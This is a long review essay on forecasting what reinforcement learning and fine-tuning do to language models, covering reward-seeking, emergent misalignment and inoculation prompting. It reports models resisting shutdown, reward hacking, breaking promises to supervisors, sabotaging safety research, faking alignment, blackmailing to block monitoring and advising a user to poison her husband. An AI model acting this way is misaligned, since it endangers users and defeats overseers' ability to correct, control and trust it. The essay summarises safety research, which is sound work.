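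Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognized the trash and picked it up. The robot may learn that the button produces the reward, but it has never been reinforced for seeking the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as a full bin. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy do not refute this argument, because they require far more exploration than a real agent carries out. In the 2024 essay, Turner describes both power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

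Paul Christiano, who co-authored early work on learning from human preferences, argued in a comment on the 2022 essay that if a model understands the world well, choosing actions by their expected reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He concluded that gradient descent should favour reward-directed policies over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that this depends on how often reward and task diverge in training. With human raters they diverge constantly, because a model can almost always score slightly better by tailoring its output to what the rater will like.

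With enough optimization, reward becomes a good guide to a model's behaviour even on inputs where reward and the intended task diverge. Suppose a grader wrongly rewards one particular error on 1% of the training prompts and gives the correct answer nothing. With a weak KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty makes the error far more likely on those prompts. But we can infer little about the model's goal from this, because a model that pursues reward would earn the same amount as one that does the task but has memorized the grader's mistakes. Further optimization on the same prompts with the same grader cannot separate them by reward, but training with a different grader could.

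The dispute also depends on the algorithm and the starting model. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner had not yet analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. The text used to pretrain these models already discusses rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about them from the start. Researchers have since begun to measure how much this happens.

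### Language models that avoided shutdown

Reports from 2025 and 2026 that language models resist shutdown appear to confirm the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive test, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

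The models may instead have resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. They had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace the model, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Ambiguity probably accounts for most of the resistance, although Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

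These results do not confirm the theorems, because a theorem about most reassignments of a reward function is compatible with any rate of resistance in a particular model. The theorems also would not have predicted which models would resist or which wording would stop the resistance. The underdetermination argument suggests a simpler explanation. If training rewards finished problems and rarely includes a request to stop, then "finish the problems" and "finish the problems unless told to stop" earn nearly the same reward, and only a test can show which one a model has learned.

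### Forecasts within the training distribution

Only forecasts about behaviour on the training distribution survive the underdetermination argument. This distribution is the range of inputs on which training computes the objective. The forecasts include the error rate at a given $\beta$, the relative odds of equally good answers, the extra length of wrong answers under GRPO, and whether a new reward will increase flattery. They still depend on whether training gets close enough to the optimum, or follows the predicted path. For chatbots, they can cover much of ordinary use because developers can draw training prompts from real conversations.

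Forecasting a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation requires evidence of how similar networks have generalized, as in the maze experiments. Developers can also add the situation to training, as Shah and colleagues did by moving the coins. For shutdown, this would mean including many requests to stop and rewarding compliance, so that a model that stops would at least earn more reward than one that carries on.

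## Theories of which traits reinforcement learning selects

When two policies earn the same reward, the objective does not determine which one training produces, but the starting model and the learning process may. Recent theories try to improve forecasts based on the objective by including both. Most start from the behavioral selection model, an informal idea that treats a model's decisions as the joint effect of many learned patterns. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward, and its final influence also depends on how strong it was before training. This resembles the Bayesian reading of the tilted optimum, but it applies to learned patterns instead of single responses.

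The prior matters because quite different patterns can earn the maximum reward. One model might want reward for its own sake. Another might want something it can get only after deployment, and seek reward during training so that developers keep it. A third might have a patchwork of habits, each suited to one kind of task.

Reward also cannot strengthen a pattern that never appears in the samples. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states, exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, gives some evidence that much of reinforcement learning's effect comes from selecting among existing patterns. Reinforcement learning could train the model to match problems to different strategies from its pretraining data, and this sometimes raised performance more than improving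 the strategies did.

### How fast a trait spreads

The simplest equation comes from evolutionary biology, where it is known as the replicator equation. Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that have some trait, and let $a$ be the trait's reward advantage, the average reward of responses with the trait minus that of responses without it. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,a$$

This is the covariance rule for sycophancy with training time in place of $1/\beta$. The log-odds of the trait grow at the constant rate $a$. If $a = 0.2$, a trait that starts in 1% of responses (log-odds of −4.6) takes $4.6/0.2$, or about 23 time units, to reach 50% (log-odds of 0), and about another 23 to reach 99%.

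Under the equation, a rare trait grows as fast, relative to its frequency, as a fairly common one. But as with mode collapse, ordinary gradient ascent changes a policy less in response to outputs it rarely produces. Gradient ascent on the trait's log-odds multiplies the growth rate by a further $p(1-p)$. The table gives the time a trait with an advantage of 0.2 takes to reach 50%. The learning rate sets the unit of time, so times can be compared only within a column.

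| Starting share | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 66 |
| 1% | 23 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 5,064 |

Making the trait ten times rarer adds about 12 units to the time in the first column and multiplies the time in the second by eight or nine. A forecast for a rare but dangerous trait therefore depends heavily on the update rule. Traits in a real network share parameters, so the network may not follow either column. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its analysis of how the starting point shapes training.

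### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking means acting on a belief about what the grader will reward instead of on the task as intended, where the grader is whatever scores the output. Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal leaves open when it does. A 2026 forum post, *Physics of RL*, tackles this question with a toy model that sorts every response into one of two kinds, those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that use a direct method for the task. It adds three quantities to the replicator equation:

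- The skill gap is the difference in expected reward between the two kinds of response.
- Learnability is how quickly each kind improves with practice. A kind of response that the model uses more often gets more practice.
- Transfer is how much a change learned in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts with higher rewards and the direct method improves slowly. It can also take over with no initial advantage if it improves faster than the direct method.

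A simplified version shows where variety comes in. Suppose that reward-seeking always earns a reward of 1, while the direct method earns $\ell$, which starts low and rises with practice:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k_p\, p(1-p)(1-\ell), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = k_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

The two quantities are in a race. Once the direct method works every time, reward-seeking has no advantage left, and once every response is reward-seeking, the direct method gets no practice. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

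$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = \kappa\,\frac{p}{\ell}, \quad \kappa = \frac{k_p}{k_\ell} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = p_0\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The final share of reward-seeking is therefore $p_0\,\ell_0^{-\kappa}$, or 100% if that number exceeds 1.

Suppose that training now covers $N$ environments at once, and that a tenth of each gain in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, while direct methods, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, do not carry over. Then $\kappa$ is multiplied by $1 + 0.1(N-1)$. The results below assume a starting share of 1%, a direct method that initially works 20% of the time, and $\kappa = 1$ for a single environment.

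| Environments | κ | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 11 | 2 | 25% |
| 20 or more | at least 2.9 | 100% |

With a starting share of 0.1%, the takeover requires 34 environments. If the share follows the ordinary gradient instead, a trait ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a relation like the one for the ordinary gradient, with the variety needed forming a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting share on logarithmic axes.

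In the simplified version, the result depends on reward-seeking transferring better between environments than direct methods do. If both transferred equally well, $\kappa$ would stay at 1 and the final share would stay at 5%, however many environments there were. *Physics of RL* finds a weaker condition in simulations where the environments differ from one another. There, variety favours reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking improves rewards on average and transfers at least as well as direct methods.

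The post acknowledges several simplifications. Its model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve reward-seeking on that task, which is probably unrealistic. It also assumes that transfers from different environments add up, and it represents the whole tendency to seek reward as a single number. One commenter objected that the model ignores the extra effort of thinking about the grader, which training may not favour if the AI must solve the task anyway to please the grader. Another source of doubt is that general skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between environments. More varied training would strengthen those skills too, and they might close the gap in reward before reward-seeking spread.

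Nobody knows the value of any of the three quantities for a frontier model. The post proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure or set them. Researchers would train each model on single environments, then check whether a lower starting share is enough when training covers many environments. That experiment could refute the theory. The post argues that analysing existing large runs would be hopeless because nobody could isolate any one assumption.

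### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take a different route and start from something that must be true. Let $s(y)$ score how much of a trait response $y$ has, and let $\omega(y)$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities sum to one. If the scoring function itself changes by $\Delta s$ during the step, the average trait level changes by

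$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega\,(s + \Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

with all averages taken under the old policy. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is the selection term, the part of the change that comes from some responses becoming more common than others. The last term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a given response. For a trait of the text itself it is zero, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For a trait measured inside the network it may not be, because training can change how the network represents the trait.

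Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely and every other answer 0.975 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.22 and the average of $s$ is 0.20, so the covariance is 0.02 and the share of flattering answers rises to 22%. Multiplying 20% by 1.1 gives the same result without the equation. The equation needs the new policy's probabilities as an input, so it cannot predict them.

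Soubki and colleagues show how a trait can spread even when the reward ignores it. They call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which were bred only for tameness but also developed floppy ears and curled tails. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each, a hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

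They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions using a GRPO-style method. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, and measured sycophancy by how much a wrong suggestion changed the model's answers. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

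Following the hints could itself earn reward, though, so sycophancy was not quite a passive hitchhiker here. With four options, a model that can't do the sums guesses right 25% of the time, so it gains from following hints that are right more often than that. This argument gives the direction of the result before training, without the Price equation. It does not settle the size, since doing the sums correctly would have earned even more reward.

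The second experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems and tracked 15 internal features. Soubki and colleagues measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, which kept the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, the Price estimate of each change correlated at 0.98 with the measured change.

That figure measures the accuracy of the sampling, not of a forecast. A correlation of 0.5 would have meant too few samples or a bug in the code, and would not have been evidence against the theory. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the equation as an accounting mechanism rather than a way to forecast training.

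A forecast requires knowing $\omega$ from another source. If each response's probability grows in proportion to its reward above the average, so that $\omega = 1 + \eta\,(r - \bar r)$ for a small step size $\eta$, the selection term becomes $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$ and the replicator equation follows. This assumption fails in likelihood displacement, where the preferred responses have $\omega$ below 1 because they share parameters with the rejected ones and lose probability as a result.

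The experiment with internal features included a small test of such a forecast. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active. But most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept rising afterwards. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size, and a forecast for a long run would need to update the correlation during training.

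### Trait Selection Decomposition

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across different models and reinforcement-learning setups, and they hope developers will be able to use it to find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait.

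Even an accurate decomposition of a past change only describes that change. To make a forecast, researchers would have to measure the pressures early in a run and use them to predict later changes. Measured pressures can also help test arguments that have so far been qualitative, which is one of the framework's stated aims. For example, researchers could check whether the pressure toward reward-seeking grows as they add environments, as *Physics of RL* predicts.

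### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

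$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

where $R_1$ is the rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and $R_2$ the rate when users do. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to give the grader and users conflicting preferences. When early trials stated only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please users.

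Højmark and colleagues tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. It failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

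They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at acting on whatever the documents contained. On two of the four main tests, however, the gap grew only slightly and the evidence was mixed.

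The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who saw only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint the more honest of the two.

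These results agree with the selection theories about the direction of change, but they are not a strong test. *Physics of RL* was written after its author had seen reward-seeking reasoning in an earlier study, which used the first and last of the same o3 checkpoints. The theory did not predict how large the effect would be or when it would begin. The results also come from a single run that did not vary the number of environments, so they cannot show whether variety was the cause.

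Evidence about the quantities in the equations would be more useful, and a little exists. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward. The first result gives a rough estimate of $p$. The second suggests that $a$ is positive, although suppressing part of a network can also lower its reward by damaging the network more generally.

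### The null result on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after verifiable-reward training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on these checkpoints and did not find the effect.

One possible explanation is that Olmo 3 had less reinforcement learning, or a less varied kind. This is consistent with the replicator equation, in which reward-seeking with a starting share of 1% and an advantage of 0.2 reaches 7% after 10 time units and 97% after 40. Another possible explanation is that Olmo 3 knows less about graders. Højmark and colleagues expect the measurement to work best on capable models with a clear concept of who scores them, and a model without that concept has no belief for the documents to change.

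The measurement could also explain the null result. Even in the original study, models often failed to recall the documents during some tests. The two studies may also differ in fine-tuning, since Højmark and colleagues adjusted all of o3's parameters while vigji released adapters, small add-ons that leave the original parameters unchanged. Adapters cannot fully explain the null result, because they were enough to produce the effect in gpt-oss-120b. A version of that model trained to exploit flaws in its grader favoured the grader by 86 percentage points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figures were only 15 and 2, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models even after training that should encourage it.

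The selection theories can fit both o3 and Olmo 3 by assuming different starting shares, advantages or lengths of training, which is a weakness until someone measures these quantities. In *Puria's Shortform*, which uses the same framework, Puria (2026) doubts that researchers can yet predict how an intervention will change a model's motives. For example, removing a model's general knowledge about graders might reduce reward-seeking. It might also separate the habit of following instructions to the letter from automated graders, so that the habit spreads to work that people judge.

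Olmo 3 is well suited to testing a forecast because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could use the earlier checkpoint to estimate how often the model reasons about graders and how much reward this gains, then publish the expected shift before measuring the later checkpoint. If the forecast were close to zero, the null result would count in the theory's favour.

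## Emergent misalignment and forecasts made from training data

Theories of trait selection start from a trait that someone has already decided to track, but early in 2025 researchers found a failure that nobody had been tracking. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began to praise Nazis and to write that AI should enslave humans. They named this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on subjects that the training data never mention, emergent misalignment. Unlike the standard cases of goal misgeneralization, it appeared in response to ordinary questions that the model had previously answered well.

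### The insecure-code experiment

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a simple programming request with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the trained model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. When a user complained about their husband, the trained model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. But Evans (2025), one of the researchers, points out in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

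The team also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code and produced no misalignment. The second kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and it produced almost no misalignment.

The researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and grew curious when the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the respondents rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Few failures of alignment training have such a record of what experts expected, and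 without one, people can easily believe afterwards that the result was obvious.

### Why the loss is the same for both datasets

The insecure-code dataset and the teaching dataset contain the same answers, and both runs minimize the same supervised loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ the code that follows it. Suppose the policy had a separate adjustable entry for every prompt. Rewording the requests would then only rename the entries. Either dataset would teach the model the same code and leave its answers to all other questions unchanged. The formula alone therefore cannot show that one dataset is more dangerous than the other, or that either would affect a question about marriage.

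In a real network, prompts share parameters. A small training step of size $\eta$ on one example changes the log-probability of an answer $e$ to an unrelated question $q$ by approximately

$$\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid q)$$

Likelihood displacement arises from the same kind of overlap between gradients. Here the wording of the request does matter, because the gradients depend on how the pretrained network represents the request. Anyone with access to the weights could have measured this overlap for both datasets before training, but they would have had to choose $q$ and $e$ first. Few people would have thought to check whether training on insecure Python makes a model more likely to recommend Hitler as a dinner guest.

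A short trial run would have given a warning more easily. Evans reports that misaligned answers and insecure code both became more common gradually, and that a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models appeared very early in training.

A request for flawed code already makes flawed code more likely, so the gradients are smaller and training changes the model less. This simpler effect may explain part of the contrast between the datasets.

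### Changing only the framing

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to pass coding tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking, in environments from Anthropic's production training. The models then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Later RLHF only partly fixed this. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that looked aligned in chats but remained misaligned when programming.

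In some runs, the researchers changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task, to present reward hacking as acceptable. Successful hacks earned the same reward as before. These models also learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so a model had to cheat to pass. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model blackmails someone to block a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague for misconduct. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Models trained with a prompt that approved of hacking scored about the same as models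 that never learned to hack.

This comparison directly tests whether the objective determines the outcome. If the reward and the algorithm determined how a model behaves outside its training tasks, both groups would have become equally misaligned. Technically, a new system prompt does change the objective, because the objective averages over prompts. But prompts enter the formula only as labels, so it can't be used to calculate the effect of their wording.

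The prompt also affects which answers the model samples during reinforcement learning, so the two groups did not learn from identical examples. For instance, Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompts can speed up hacking. The insecure-code experiment avoids this problem because both datasets contain the same answers.

Inoculation prompts do not always protect against misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six versions of the prompt. All six runs learned to hack, and the highest misalignment on two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But they ran each version only once. Their models also seldom became very misaligned, so there was little for a prompt to prevent.

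Framing can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the teaching dataset on GPT-4.1. The trained models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding a note about preparing class materials raised the rate to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking also depended on the prompt, with two Qwen models hacking nearly every time when given a permissive instruction and almost never without it. So inoculation may work partly by tying the bad behaviour to the training prompt.

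It is also not easy to predict which prompt wording will work. Anthropic found that how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour before training correlates only noisily with how well it protects.

### What the later explanations forecast

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed that a model learns many personas, or types of character, during pretraining, and that training on bad examples strengthens a misaligned one. The idea resembles Bayesian updating. In a hypothetical case, a model starts with a 0.1% chance of playing a malicious character, who slips flaws into code half the time, while a helpful character does so 1% of the time. One example of flawed code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the chance to about 5%, and a second raises it to about 71%. If the user asks for flawed code, the odds don't change, because both characters write it equally often.

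The example gets the direction right for both datasets but greatly exaggerates the speed. The Decoder reports that models trained on 500 unique examples showed little misalignment.

The persona account also does not explain why the model adopts a character who is malicious everywhere rather than one who is malicious only when writing code, since both fit the training examples equally well. Evans argues that this happens because every training example is bad, so nothing rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

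Evans's argument implies that misalignment should be confined to programming if the dataset also contains good behaviour outside programming. Dubiński and colleagues later mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o with and without a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
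|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

This is good support for the argument, and an earlier experiment had already given similar evidence. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, it was misaligned only when the phrase was present. For a developer, the table means that a small share of good data can let a model pass standard tests while much of the problem remains.

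Persona theories also suggest that training on other signs of bad character should have the same effect. Models trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, did become misaligned, as did models trained on bad medical advice. But *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) also reports misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, which are not malicious. A persona theory can't forecast which datasets will cause misalignment if its defenders can fit it to any dataset, for example by arguing that odd tastes also suggest an odd character.

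Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They rewrote several datasets to turn advice into code or code into advice while keeping the content the same. Code produced less misalignment than advice, with an average difference of 52.5%. They also compared the "misalignment directions" of models trained on different datasets. Each is a difference between averages of one trained model's internal activations, and researchers can use it to raise or lower that model's misalignment. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. One would expect more overlap if the medical advice and insecure code datasets strengthened the same persona.

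All these theories are harder to test because misalignment is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples quickly realigned a misaligned model, but then traced most of the apparent improvement to differences in response length.

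### Forecasting from the data

Since the same loss can produce such different models, it makes sense to look for warnings in the training data, but reading the examples one at a time is not enough. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, yet the models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. Misalignment on questions of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

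Li and colleagues forecast which prompts will bring out misalignment. Before training, they measured the distance between the model's internal representation of each prompt and the average representation of the training prompts. After training, closer prompts produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is impressive for such a simple measure, but the figure somewhat overstates how well it predicts. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise. They also reported the best layer of each network, which a forecaster could not have known in advance, though many other layers also showed the correlation.

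Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ask a broader question: will fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset make a given failure more common? Their AlignmentForecastBench contains over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception and sycophancy. The answer is yes if the failure increases significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning would cause. They built a forecaster that combines four signals, all available before training:

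| Signal | Source |
|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs |
| Coherence | An AI auditor's reading of how consistently the dataset pushes toward this failure |
| Breadth | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure |
| Susceptibility | How often the model already shows the failure before fine-tuning |

Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to runs with 12 weaker models to turn the signals into a probability that the failure will emerge. They tested it on the five strongest models and on datasets not used in the fitting. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

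| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Open model trained on the task | 0.682 |
| Best frontier model prompted directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| The target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

Most of the skill therefore comes from the signals, and the regression mainly makes the probabilities more accurate. The Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, was 0.134 when the regression combined the signals and 0.206 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Failures emerged in about 22% of test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted 22% would have scored about 0.172, better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

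All the runs in the benchmark used supervised fine-tuning, so a forecast based only on the form of the loss would be the same for every dataset and could not rank them. But a variance analysis by Chen and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than either the model or the type of failure.

The regression relies almost entirely on breadth. A dataset that pushes strongly toward one kind of misbehaviour tends to produce others, as the persona account would suggest. But breadth is computed from the coherence scores, so the regression weights cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two.

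The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option among four. A model that picks the flattering option more often may not flatter users more in conversation. To examine this gap, Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose less in models trained on the filtered data than in models trained on the full set. In open-ended audits, where another AI probes the model over many turns, GPT-4.1's misalignment rose by 0.09 points with filtering and 0.13 without, a difference within the margin of error.

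Like scaling laws, these forecasts extrapolate from earlier runs, so they could not have predicted emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it. They also apply only to failures on the list, and Chen and colleagues tested them only on datasets of 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead studies training effects through the broad values expressed in a dataset, an approach that might depend less on a list of known failures.

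### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly across samples or phrasings, usually with its own outputs as the training labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that it affects different failures in opposite ways. They applied seven methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table covers the five methods that generate new training labels.

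| Failure | Runs in which it became rarer |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on spurious cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani also derived a condition for these changes when a method uses best-of-$n$ sampling with a score such as the model's own confidence. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that are misaligned. Keeping the top-scoring answer increases misalignment if $\eta$ rises with $s$ and decreases it if $\eta$ falls. This condition is closely related to the covariance rule, and developers can check it before training.

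The theorem correctly describes one part of the procedure, but a different part produced most of the results. The measured curves were nearly flat, so the theorem implied little change, yet misalignment often changed a great deal. One method cut reward hacking by 22 percentage points even when it drew only one answer and so had no others to choose from. Africa and Mani conclude that fine-tuning on freshly generated answers shifts the model by itself, whichever answers the method keeps.

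Selection and revision did seem to matter for sycophancy. Training a model on its own answers barely changed its sycophancy, but having the model revise those answers first raised it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery survives because it takes much the same form every time, whereas reward hacks vary. They also found that ordinary instruction tuning protected models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones.

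### When alignment training carries over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training data, but no more predictably than bad behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas dropped to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

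Another approach is to train a model on documents about good AI behaviour before its main alignment training. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the benefits often disappeared after further training and in more realistic tests.

Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that a model's stated views can be misleading. They wanted to replace the inoculation prompt with a belief, so they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably, even in debates and under hostile prompts. But after learning to hack, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, higher than every run without the documents. If emergent misalignment came from a model judging its own conduct to be bad, training on the documents should have prevented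 it.

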